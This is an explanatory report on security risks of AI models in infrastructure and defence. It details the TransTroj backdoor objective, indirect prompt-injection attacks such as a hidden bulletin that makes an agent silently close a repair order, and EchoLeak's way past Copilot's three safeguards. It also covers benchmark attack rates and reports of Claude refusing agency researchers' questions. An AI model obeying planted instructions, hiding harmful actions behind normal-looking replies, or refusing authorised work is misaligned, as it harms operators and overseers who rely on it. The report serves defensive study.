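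In March 2025, about 45% of the Hugging Face collections with at least 1,000 monthly downloads still contained a pickle file. Users downloaded collections with pickle files more than 2.1 billion times a month. But about 1.7 billion of those downloads were from collections that also offered Safetensors, so many users may never have opened the pickle version.

Zhao and colleagues also rated GGUF, a format people use to run language models on their own computers, as safe, but that rating now needs a qualification. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan of all 3,273,389 public model collections on Hugging Face, which found five malicious GGUF models with 2,428 downloads in total. The main campaign hid a Windows remote-control program in the file and made the model print the command that would unpack it. *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen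 auf Hugging Face* (KIberblick, 2026) reports that three of the five models instead tried to get AI agents to download and run a script.

Opening these files did no harm unless a person or an agent then ran the command. The 2024 rating therefore still holds for code that runs on loading, but a file in a safe format can still be unsafe. Düzgün counts every download as a victim in the title, although some users may never have run the command. KIberblick found that Hugging Face had disabled all five collections by 29 November 2026, but one of the files was still available on another site, Ollama.

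In May 2026, a fake copy of an OpenAI release delivered malware through a script rather than the model file, according to the security company HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026). The copy's instructions told users to run the script, which installed a program that steals passwords. The copy showed over 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* quotes HiddenLayer as saying this figure was "almost certainly artificially inflated" to make the copy look legitimate.

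### How a backdoor survives fine-tuning

A model file that contains only numbers can still carry a backdoor, because those numbers determine how the model behaves. Fine-tuning changes the numbers, so it might remove the backdoor by accident. The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) reported that retraining the whole model virtually eliminated simple backdoors, while retraining only the last layer could leave them in place. *BadPre* (2021) described a backdoor in language models that fine-tuning would not erase, because the user's training examples never contain the trigger.

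*Model Supply Chain Poisoning* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2024), presented at the ACM Web Conference in 2025, introduces TransTroj, a backdoor for image models designed to survive fine-tuning. A pre-trained image model turns each picture into a list of numbers called an embedding, and similar pictures get similar embeddings. The user adds a final layer that learns which embeddings go with which labels, then fine-tunes the whole model.

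Suppose the attacker wants a car's model to mistake other signs for yield signs. The attacker downloads ten pictures of yield signs and averages their embeddings to get a target, r. Next, a program designs the trigger, t, a faint pattern added to every pixel of a picture. It adjusts the pattern until pictures that contain it have embeddings close to r, even in the clean model. The attacker then retrains the model to make this sum as large as possible:

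similarity(B(x + t), r) + 10 × similarity(B(x), C(x))

Here x is an ordinary picture, C is the clean model and B the backdoored one. The left-hand term makes the backdoored model respond to any picture with the trigger as it would to a yield sign. The right-hand term keeps its response to ordinary pictures unchanged, so that it still passes tests. When the user later trains the final layer to recognise yield signs, that layer also learns to label pictures with the trigger as yield signs. The attacker needs no access to the user's data.

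The table shows how often three backdoors worked on a set of German traffic signs after 20 rounds of fine-tuning. BadEncoder and NeuBA are earlier attacks.

| Pre-trained model | BadEncoder | NeuBA | TransTroj | Accuracy without a backdoor | Accuracy with TransTroj |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 5.8% | 7.7% | 100% | 98.5% | 98.8% |
| VGG-11 | 5.7% | 53.3% | 94.0% | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.3% | 67.9% | 100% | 98.7% | 99.0% |

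Across these three models and six sets of images, TransTroj succeeded between 91.5% and 100% of the time. One model could also carry five backdoors at once, each with its own trigger and target.

The tests used stored images, and their result would be hard to reproduce on a road. The trigger changes every pixel, so the attacker would have to alter the picture after the camera had taken it, and a sticker on a sign would not be enough. Making the trigger fainter sharply reduced the success rate. The attacker must also choose a target that the user's model will have to recognise, and persuade the user to download the tampered model.

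A backdoor may also affect tasks the attacker never considered. *The Ripple Effect* (2025), a preprint, studies this in language models that users fine-tune for purposes unrelated to the original attack.

### What inspection can find

A scanner that looks for harmful code won't detect backdoored weights, and Safetensors doesn't protect against them either. Ordinary accuracy tests are little better. On the traffic signs, the tampered ResNet-18 scored slightly higher than the clean one, so a buyer who chose by accuracy would have picked the tampered model. The largest drop in accuracy in the main tests was about 3.6 percentage points, for one model on pictures of pets.

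Users can try to remove a backdoor without finding it first. Wang and colleagues tested two ways of doing this on ResNet-18, again with pictures of pets. The first was to reset the model's last layers before fine-tuning, which had little effect until they reset four. The attack success rate then fell from 99.7% to 32.9%, but accuracy also fell, from 88.3% to 79.5%. The second was to switch off the channels that ordinary pictures rarely activate. With half the model's channels off, the attack still worked 89.6% of the time and accuracy fell to 76.7%.

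These results show that two removal methods have significant drawbacks and do not fully remove the backdoor. They do not show that such a backdoor is undetectable, because the researchers did not test any method that searches for the trigger. A buyer can also compare the file's cryptographic hash with the one the original publisher gives, which would expose a tampered copy but not a backdoor that the publisher had built in.

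It is unclear how many public models carry backdoors of this kind. Zhao and colleagues scanned for malicious code, so they would have missed a model whose only fault was in its weights.

### Depending on a supplier's service

Even without an attack, an online AI service can stop overnight, or its supplier can replace the model with a new version that may behave differently from the one the customer tested. A downloaded model keeps working if its publisher goes out of business.

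Reliance on a few suppliers also means that many operators can lose the same service at once. If ten water companies use models from ten independent suppliers, each with a 5% chance of withdrawing its service in a given year, there is a 40% chance that at least one company loses its model, but almost no chance that all ten do. If all ten use the same supplier, there is a 5% chance that all ten lose their models together. The average number of companies affected is 0.5 in both cases, but companies can help a neighbour only if their own systems still work.

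It is hard to tell from the research how much infrastructure operators depend on a few commercial models. *Strengthening AI Critical Infrastructure Security with the MIT AI Risk Repository* (2025), from the European Conference on Cyber Warfare and Security, includes supply-chain threats in a framework for assessing risk, but the framework comes from a review of earlier literature. Losing a service would matter most where the operator had let older safeguards lapse. A pumping station that still had fixed alarm limits could keep running without its AI detector, but with less warning of subtle faults.

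### Should armed forces use commercial models?

*Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, West and Whittaker, 2024), a policy paper from the AI Now Institute and the messaging organisation Signal, argues that armed forces may need to keep their systems separate from commercial foundation models. Commercial foundation models are general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, that companies train on huge amounts of public and private data.

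Their main security argument is that commercial models lack the traceability normally required of military and safety-critical systems. Makers of those systems have to document where every component came from, to show that nobody has tampered with it. Developers of commercial models cannot do this for web data that anyone may have altered, or for the contributions of the many people who label examples and rate the model's answers. Any of these people could introduce a backdoor, deliberately or by accident.

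Khlaaf and colleagues add that attackers can bypass safeguards added by fine-tuning, because they can always build attacks that transfer across all existing foundation models. That claim is stronger than the evidence from other systems suggests. Transfer attacks on cars and aircraft detectors worked against some targets and failed against others, although those were not foundation models. The paper reports no experiments of its own, and much of its evidence about attacks concerns civilian models.

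They also recognise that a model built only for military use would still make mistakes, and that an enemy who could observe its outputs might still extract its data. It would need enough military data to train on, and such data is scarce even for detectors that only have to recognise vehicles.

The main argument for commercial models is that they are among the most capable available. In October 2026, 17 former US national security officials told a court that excluding a leading supplier could limit the government's access to advanced AI while it competes with China. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that they cited the Pentagon's continued interest in Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced cybersecurity abilities. They also warned that companies would hesitate to add safeguards if they could lose the Pentagon's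 business over any it disliked.

Even a very capable model may contain a fault nobody can trace, so this argument does not remove the concern about traceability. Whether the benefit outweighs the risk depends on the use. An army can check a model's summary of a public document against the original, but it may have no time to check a target the model has picked out during an attack.

### The Pentagon drops Claude

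The officials were commenting on the clearest public case of a defence ministry giving up a supplier's model. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. The decision threatened a contract worth up to $200 million, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*.

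The dispute over Claude arose without anyone tampering with the model. The appeals court relied on government evidence that the model had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had objected that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the department feared people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation.

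Two courts reached opposite results under different laws. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. According to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*, she found that the company had no secret access to models running in national security systems and that its technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. She also noted that Hegseth had proposed using emergency powers to force Anthropic to provide its technology days before the designation. That proposal suggests the department did not consider Claude easy to replace.

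On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion by two votes to one, under a separate law on government purchasing. The majority held that this law does not require the supplier to have a bad motive. It also found that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might change Claude so that it would not do authorised work, as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. The ruling does not directly contradict Lin's finding, because a company without access to a running model can still build new restrictions into the next version.

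The Pentagon had already begun removing Claude from its work earlier in the year. The appeals ruling lets it bar contractors from using Anthropic's products on defence contracts, but leaves other federal agencies free to use them. The case shows that a defence ministry can lose a model through a dispute over its use, but public reports do not show how much the removal disrupted military work.

Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant the request, because it had reversed three major rulings that had favoured the government since 2018.

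## Language-model assistants: instructions hidden in what they read

Many organisations now use language models as assistants that search files and summarise email. An assistant is called an agent if it can also act through tools, which are functions such as "send email" that other software carries out when the model calls them. Attackers exploit both assistants and agents through indirect prompt injection, which means planting instructions in what the model reads. This can work even when the model has no backdoor and no harmful code.

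### Why the model can't tell the difference

A language model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and any documents the assistant has fetched as one sequence of tokens. Training makes the model more likely to obey some parts of that sequence than others, but nothing guarantees that it will ignore instructions in a document. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) write in *AgentDojo* that these models lack a formal way to distinguish instructions from data.

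Databases had a similar weakness, because attackers could type commands into a web form that expected a name. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the name separately, or by rejecting names in the wrong format. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explains that format checks don't work reliably for language models, because ordinary language has no fixed format. A developer can put markers around a document and tell the model to ignore any instructions between them, but the markers are also text.

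Suppose the engineers at the pumping station use an agent that searches manuals, reads the maintenance log and closes work orders. An attacker emails them a fake service bulletin for their pump. In white type on a white background, the attacker has added a paragraph telling AI tools that vibration warnings on this pump model are a sensor fault, and to close any work order about such warnings without comment. An engineer files the bulletin with the manuals.

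Weeks later, a colleague asks the agent which repairs are urgent. The agent's search returns the bulletin along with the log. The model follows the hidden paragraph and closes the order to replace a worn bearing, which the software allows because the colleague's account has permission to close orders. The agent then lists the other repairs, and nobody notices that one is missing. The attacker has done this without breaking into the network or calculating a gradient, but cannot tell whether the attack worked.

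### The first demonstrations

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the concept of indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*, a paper at the ACM Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security. One of their targets was Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, whose workings they could not see. They hid instructions in web pages on their own computers and opened the pages in a browser that let Bing Chat read them. The instructions steered the assistant, in most cases for the rest of the conversation. Bing Chat ended the session if a user typed certain forbidden instructions, but it followed the same instructions when it read them on a page.

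They also built mock applications on GPT-4, with imitation mailboxes and websites. An email assistant read a message with hidden instructions, looked up the user's contacts and sent the instructions on to them, so the text spread like a computer worm. Another assistant saved part of the attacker's text in its long-term memory and came under the attacker's control again in a later session.

Attacks on GitHub Copilot, which suggests computer code, worked in small examples but much less well in larger programs. Greshake and colleagues showed through examples that the attack was possible, but they did not report how often it succeeded.

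### AgentDojo's 629 cases

Debenedetti and colleagues measured success rates in a paper at NeurIPS 2024. They simulated an office, a Slack messaging workspace, a bank and a travel agency, with 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals between them. Pairing each task with each goal in the same setting gives

(40 × 6) + (21 × 5) + (16 × 9) + (20 × 7) = 629 test cases

After each run, a program checked whether the attacker had achieved their goal, for example whether money had left the account. The researchers did not use a language model for this check because the injected text might have fooled that model too.

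The main attack was a short message that claimed to come from the user and asked the agent to do the attacker's task first. These are the results for five of the ten models:

| Model | User tasks completed without an attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.2% | 33.9% |
| GPT-4o | 69.0% | 47.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66.6% | 11.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 34.5% | 20.0% |
| Command R+ | 25.4% | 1.0% |

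More capable models tended to be easier to attack, partly because weak models often fail at the attacker's task as well as the user's. Command R+'s low figure is therefore not evidence of good security. Claude 3 Opus was an exception to the trend, being capable and fairly resistant. The success rate against the best agents is given as below 25% in the paper's introduction, which does not match the paper's results.

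The wording of the attack affected its success more than knowing the names of the user and the model did. In a separate comparison on GPT-4o, the main message succeeded 57.7% of the time, while a plain order to ignore previous instructions succeeded 5.4%. Knowing the names added only about two percentage points, although a wrong guess at either name roughly halved the success rate. Attacks in the Slack setting succeeded 92% of the time. One travel attack, which required the agent to book an expensive hotel and email out personal data, never succeeded.

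Debenedetti and colleagues then added defences to GPT-4o:

| Defence | Attack success rate | User tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | 50% |
| Repeat the user's request after each tool call | 27.8% | 67% |
| Separate program that detects injections | About 8% | 21% |
| Tool filter | 7.5% | 56% |

The detector stopped most attacks but raised so many false alarms that the agent completed far fewer tasks. The tool filter makes the model choose the tools it needs before it reads any outside text, and blocks all other tools. An agent asked to summarise email can then read messages but not send them.

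The filter cannot stop an attack that needs only the tools the user's task requires, which was true in 17% of the cases. It also fails when the agent cannot know which tools it needs until it has read something. Finally, it cannot stop an instruction that only changes the answer, such as text in a hotel listing that gets the hotel recommended.

### Newer models and persistent attackers

Newer models resist hidden instructions better. The preprint *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with AI developers and government institutes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. An attempt succeeded only if the agent did something harmful and its reply showed no sign of it. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini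 2.5 Pro.

Participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to make the agent take. Real attackers seldom have this information, so Dziemian and colleagues describe the results as an upper bound on agents' vulnerability to a single-turn attack. But the rates are per attempt, and a real attacker could succeed more often by sending several emails.

In another Gray Swan test, 4.7% of single attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. At least one attack succeeded in 33.6% of cases after ten attempts and in 63% after 100. If attempts were independent, the formula for false traffic signs, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, would predict 38% and 99%. The lower observed rates suggest that almost any wording fails in some situations, while in others an attack succeeds within a few attempts.

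The success of an attack also depends on the setting. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model worked through a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, rising to 78.6% by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, a May 2026 preprint that ran AgentDojo on 13 models, also found that their behaviour varied substantially.

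Anthropic says its Mythos 5 model has the best result so far on a Gray Swan prompt-injection benchmark. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rarely failed against attacks made directly through chat, but failed more often against those that came through tools and outside content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). Attacks through outside content are the ones that matter for an assistant that reads other people's documents.

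### EchoLeak

The best-documented flaw in a widely used office assistant is EchoLeak, which the security company Aim Security found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in January 2025. Copilot can read an employee's email and any files the employee can open. Reddy and Gujral's case study for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence explains how one email from outside the organisation could make Copilot leak the contents of those emails and files.

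The email looked like an ordinary business request. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents. The instructions in the email made Copilot write sensitive details into the web address of an image. The employee's software then loaded the image without a click, which sent the details to the attacker's server.

Microsoft had three safeguards against this. The email's wording got past a program that looks for injected instructions, and an unusual link format got past a filter that removes outside links. The third safeguard allowed images only from approved sites, but a Microsoft Teams service on the approved list would fetch the attacker's address on request.

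Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, disclosed it in June and reported no evidence that anyone had used it against customers. EchoLeak was a researchers' demonstration on a commercial product, although Reddy and Gujral call it the first "real-world" attack of its kind. The attack could disclose information but not change files or operate equipment. According to the preprint *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database lists it at 7.5.

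*Trust No AI* (2024), also a preprint, describes a Copilot flaw found before EchoLeak that leaked data if the user clicked a link. Microsoft fixed it in July 2024. In 2025, researchers showed that an email could make ChatGPT's research agent send out data from a connected Gmail account. The agent sent the data from OpenAI's servers, so a company monitoring its own computers might not have detected the leak.

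Criminals have since begun to try the method. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda found emails designed to manipulate both people and their AI assistants, though this does not show that any of the emails worked.

### Assistants in plants and headquarters

A water company's office staff may use the same assistants as any other business, so an attack like EchoLeak could expose network plans or passwords. Whether it could also affect pumps and other equipment depends on how closely the assistants are connected to them.

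Zentera's *How to Secure AI Agent Access to Operational Technology* lists maintenance agents that query the historian (the plant's archive of readings), engineering assistants that read and change controller programs, and suppliers' support agents that connect remotely. Zentera sells security products and gives no figures to support its claim that such connections are forming in most industrial companies.

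Manufacturers describe more modest uses. Food Engineering's *Control AI Access in the OT Environment* quotes a product manager at Mitsubishi Electric Iconics, which makes software for operators' screens. He expects AI to help first with configuring systems, because most automation systems are disconnected from the internet. His company plans an assistant that will draw symbols for the screens. He also expects assistants to build whole applications from a typed request, which would give them much more influence over what operators see.

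A control-room assistant that only gives advice could still cause harm if an operator believed its false explanation for an alarm and acted on it. Before acting, however, the operator might notice that the gauge readings did not match the explanation.

Intelligence staff cannot easily avoid this problem, because they have to read what the enemy writes. An enemy could plant instructions in a public post, or in a document it expects the other side to capture, to make an assistant leave a troop movement out of its summary. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic confirms that a commercial language model had been used in defence work, but neither AgentDojo nor the Gray Swan competition included a military task.

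Peer-reviewed tests in industrial settings are very scarce. None of the 46 attack studies in the survey by Kim and colleagues is about prompt injection. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), a November preprint, examines injection into industrial compliance documents that language models write, and states that no earlier literature directly discusses it. According to the preprint, later technical work may rely on these documents, so a false value could spread from one to the next. AgentDojo's success rates cannot substitute for industrial tests, because closing a valve involves different tools, permissions and checks from booking a hotel.

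### Do network zones already contain the risk?

Scott Reynolds, a past president of the International Society of Automation, told *Food Engineering* that operators who follow the ISA/IEC 62443 security standards should have "little risk from embedded AI". The standards call for dividing a plant's network into zones, which Cisco's *Segment the Network into Smaller Trust Zones* describes as groups of equipment with similar security requirements. Zones exchange data only through controlled connections called conduits, which carry only the traffic the operator has explicitly allowed, so an AI component cannot communicate outside its zone without permission.

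This is a strong defence against data theft, because a model running inside a closed zone could not load an image from an attacker's server, whatever the email said. The rules would also prevent an office assistant from accessing the pumps.

They help less when the assistant's job requires access. A conduit can check where a message comes from and what type it is, but not whether a hidden paragraph prompted it. The EchoLeak attack sent data out through a service on Microsoft's approved list, and that list relies on the same principle of explicit permission. The table applies the argument to Zentera's three examples. Its last two columns are inferences, since no published test covers these cases.

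| Assistant with legitimate access | What zones would still prevent | What a hidden instruction might still do |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance agent that reads the historian | Commands to controllers, and data sent outside | Recommend postponing an urgent repair |
| Engineering assistant that changes controller programs | Changes in zones it has no permission to enter | Insert a fault into a program it may edit |
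| Supplier's support agent | Access to equipment outside its permitted route | Misuse whatever the supplier's technician could reach |

An attacker's text can still enter a closed network if staff import manuals and suppliers' files. Network zones limit how far the damage can spread, but they do not prevent the injection. Reynolds's claim therefore holds best for a component that needs no outside contact and cannot issue commands, and worst for an assistant that edits controller programs.

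Other experts in the same article recommend safeguards beyond zones. Mike Carr of Xona Systems, which sells remote-access products, advises keeping AI tools away from direct control of production equipment and requiring a person to approve any change they recommend for critical infrastructure. Trout Software, another vendor, proposes placing the AI in a buffer zone between the office and control networks. To change a pump's pressure, the model would send a proposal to a person or a controlled approval process instead of sending a command to the pump.

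Approval works best when the person can check the proposal against something the assistant did not write. An operator can compare a new pressure setting with the gauge and the pump's rated limit in seconds. Checking hundreds of lines of altered controller code takes much longer. The operator can't rely on the assistant's summary instead, because a hijacked agent can do harm and still give a normal-looking reply, as the Gray Swan participants showed.

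## What attackers and operators do in practice

Researchers carried out nearly all the attacks described so far, usually to find out whether a model could fail. Criminals and saboteurs want money or damage, and they have little reason to deceive a model if a stolen password gets them the same result.

### Blurred logos instead of gradients

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that attackers mostly get past machine-learning systems with simple tricks. The position paper appeared at the IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML) in 2023. The team, which included employees of Meta and the security firm Norton, used company data that outsiders seldom see.

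Apruzzese and colleagues' best evidence comes from a commercial phishing detector, which examines screenshots of web pages to find fakes that imitate a company to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector flagged 9,174 pages as uncertain and passed them to human analysts. The researchers reviewed about 4,600 of these to find 100 that might be adversarial examples. The others were merely unfamiliar, for instance because a company had changed its logo.

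Of the 100 phishing pages, 25 changed the style of the company's name, 23 blurred its logo and 20 cropped it. Phishers have used such tricks against text-recognition software for decades, and none requires computing a model's gradients. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove how the phishers made the pages.

The sample contains only pages that the detector classified with low confidence. The detector would have classified a fully successful adversarial example as harmless with high confidence, so no analyst would have seen it. The study is therefore good evidence that simple tricks are common and partly work, but weaker evidence that nobody uses sophisticated ones.

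The second case, Facebook's spam defences, shows why fooling a model may not be enough. Facebook first checks whether a program is operating the account, then whether the account is fake or stolen, and then whether it behaves like a spammer's. A model examines the text or image only after these checks, and researchers usually attack this last model. A blocked spammer doesn't learn which check caused the block, so improving the next attempt is hard. Attacks on road signs met a similar obstacle, working on research models but mostly failing on commercial cars. The description of Facebook's defences comes from the company's side, however, and doesn't include how much spam gets through.

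The third case is a 2021 contest to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors, each of which returned a score. Four teams succeeded with every page. The winners, a team of two, used 320 queries and made their last submission on day 42. A lone competitor in third place used 608 queries and finished on day 12. Researchers often measure an attack's effort by counting queries, but the winning attack may have taken far more work despite using the fewest. At a pumping station, where each query might set off an alarm, a patient attacker who needs few queries would be more dangerous, and a government could easily pay two people for six weeks.

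Apruzzese and colleagues also reviewed all 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning published at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. They found that 89% considered only neural networks and 63% used images, while 5% dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusions. Only 20% tested a real system, a gap that later work on cars, office assistants and radio testbeds has partly filled.

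Attackers can carry out evasion attacks without using gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), a preprint, considers an attacker who makes random changes to a file and keeps whichever version works best. This can produce adversarial examples, although the search may take longer than one that uses gradients.

### What outsiders can reach

An attack also depends on what the operator lets outsiders see and change. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (USENIX Security Symposium, 2024), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 people who build or run AI systems. They asked about access to the training data, model, inputs and outputs, and compared the answers with what researchers assume.

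Outsiders could not reach the training data in 71.6% of cases. White-box evasion, which requires access to both the model and its inputs, was possible for 4.1% of the systems, and black-box evasion for 34.6%. These figures are minimums, because a quarter of the participants skipped at least one of the access questions.

At least 42% of the participants who said outsiders could not reach their training data had taken some of it from public sources, where an attacker could have altered it beforehand. Of all participants, 48.1% fine-tuned models that someone else had trained, which could already have contained a backdoor.

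Researchers have often assumed more access than this. Of 16 poisoning papers that Grosse and colleagues considered, 13 altered between 10 and 30% of the training data, as did 20 of 32 papers on backdoors. Few participants took that share of their data from public sources, and most used much less or much more. For language models, the share may be the wrong measure, since about 250 poisoned documents can be enough for an attack.

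Grosse and colleagues see a similar mismatch in the number of queries. Eight of 11 black-box evasion attacks needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, but only 4.8% of participants set a limit in that range. This comparison understates how practical the attacks are, because an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works wherever the limit is higher. About 24% of participants allowed at least 1,000 queries, and most of those set no limit.

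The survey contains little evidence about infrastructure in particular. About 42 participants worked in health care and 25 in the car industry or for its suppliers, but the published breakdown doesn't list energy, water or defence separately. A third worked for companies with fewer than 50 employees. Some of those in health care may develop software for hospitals rather than run them.

The access figures also leave out insiders, because they count only what a third party could reach. Several of the attacks on relays and water detectors assume an insider. The 4.1% figure therefore does not cover the threat from an operator's own staff and contractors. Participants could report only the routes they knew about, and Grosse and colleagues warn that the real threat may be greater.

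### When is a robust model worth its cost?

A model is adversarially robust if attackers cannot reliably make it err. Developers can try to achieve this through adversarial training, but this may require 100 to 1,000 times as much computing and usually makes the model less accurate on ordinary inputs. At the 2025 AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), Raff, Benaroch and Farris argued in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that most companies should not accept these drawbacks.

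Their argument starts from a simple cost model. An ordinary model has accuracy A, and a robust one has accuracy A − z. A share p of the inputs are attacks. An ordinary error costs cₙ and a successful attack costs cₐ. Every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, while the robust model errs on attacks only as often as it does on other inputs. The two models cost the same when

(1 − p)(1 − A)cₙ + p·cₐ = (1 − p)(1 − A + z)cₙ + p(1 − A + z)cₐ

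The left side is the ordinary model's average cost per input, and the right side is the robust model's. If both kinds of error cost the same, the equation reduces to z = pA. With an accuracy of 95% and attacks making up 1% of inputs, the robust model is worth having only if it loses less than 0.95 percentage points of accuracy, before counting the extra cost of training it.

The result changes when attacks do much more damage than ordinary errors, as Raff and colleagues acknowledge. If an attack costs r times as much, the break-even point becomes

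z = rpA / (1 − p + rp)

Suppose one in 100,000 readings at a pumping station is an attack. If a missed attack costs the same as an ordinary error, the operator should give up almost no accuracy for a robust model. If a missed attack costs 10,000 times as much, the operator could give up as much as 8.6 percentage points. These invented figures illustrate how even very rare attacks could justify a robust model where a single success might wreck equipment or cut off a town's water.

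Raff and colleagues then rate the main kinds of attack, relying on their own judgement rather than measurements. They consider evasion realistic when the attacker has little or partial knowledge of the model. They consider white-box attacks impractical because anyone with that much access usually has an easier way to do harm. For example, an intruder who wanted to change a patient's diagnosis could edit the medical record instead of the pixels of a scan. Raff and colleagues also call poisoning unrealistic, which is hard to reconcile with the experiments showing that outsiders could cheaply buy expired web domains that supply public datasets.

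They also propose cheaper ways to reduce the risk. Developers can attach a cryptographic signature to each training example and its label, which reveals any later change. At the pumping station, this would protect archived readings from tampering, but it would not detect sensor readings falsified before they were signed. Operators can restrict who can query the model, add hand-written rules and check a random sample of outputs. They can also retrain the model regularly so that attacks built on an old version stop working. However, regularly retraining an industrial detector also gives attackers an opportunity to poison its training data.

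Despite the paper's title, Raff and colleagues recommend robust models for governments, which face hostile states able to try many methods at once, and for anyone who supplies a government. They give the same advice to banks and to companies that supply models to others. This advice covers armed forces and many publicly owned utilities.

Another exception is a product that attackers can take apart at leisure. Researchers who studied the antivirus program Cylance found text that made it trust a file, and could then add that text to malware. Raff and colleagues see robust learning as one of the few workable remedies for such a product, because anyone can buy a copy. A captured drone creates much the same problem.

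### Default passwords in Poland

On 29 December 2025, saboteurs attacked at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, one of Poland's national cybersecurity teams, explains how they got in. The farms' firewalls accepted remote logins from the internet without multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Behind the firewalls, many control devices still had their factory passwords.

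The attackers loaded corrupted software into some controllers and deleted the files of others. In two cases they also disabled protective relays by deleting essential files through a default account. They could shut the relays down without the elaborate forgeries that researchers have built to deceive the detectors guarding such relays. The farms kept generating electricity, but the grid operators could no longer communicate with them.

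ITPro's *CISA shares lessons learned from Polish power grid hack* states that all the targeted systems had default usernames and passwords. CERT Polska reports that some operator-screen computers had different passwords, which the attackers tried and failed to break. They left those computers undamaged.

At the large heating plant, the attackers tried to destroy data on more than 100 computers. Security software stopped their program when it began to alter decoy files placed there to raise an alarm. They tried a slightly modified program the same day, and it also failed.

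Attackers did disrupt a smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, published in August 2026, traces their route from a wind farm's mobile router, across a private mobile network, to a controller at the plant that had a default password. From there they stopped several other controllers, which shut down a steam turbine and the water treatment system. Staff restored the plant quickly enough that customers lost neither heat nor power.

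CERT Polska thinks a language model probably wrote part of the data-wiping program used against the manufacturer. This is the only sign of AI in the attack, and it would make AI the attackers' tool rather than their target. Neither report mentions an AI system that the intruders needed to deceive, so we can't infer from the incident what they would have done if they had met one.

Reports of a rise in AI-assisted hacking in autumn 2026 also describe attackers using AI as a tool. They do not show that anyone is poisoning or evading the models that infrastructure operators use.

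If AI makes hacking cheaper, attacks on models could become more or less common. The easy routes would become even easier, so attackers would have less need to target a model. But Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued in 2022 that the expensive part of using adversarial examples is engineering a tool that produces varied attacks without recognisable marks. AI agents that write software might reduce that cost too.

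### What the incident collections contain

Searches of two public collections have not found a confirmed attack on AI used in infrastructure or defence. The AI Incident Database gathers reports of AI failures of every kind, and MITRE ATLAS catalogues ways of attacking AI, with case studies.

In August 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, which then held more than 1,600 reports. They found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". In his conference slides, Apruzzese (2023) said the team found no evidence of real incidents caused by adversarial examples. By contrast, the consultancy Gartner had predicted in 2020 that poisoning, model theft or adversarial examples would feature in 30% of cyberattacks by 2022.

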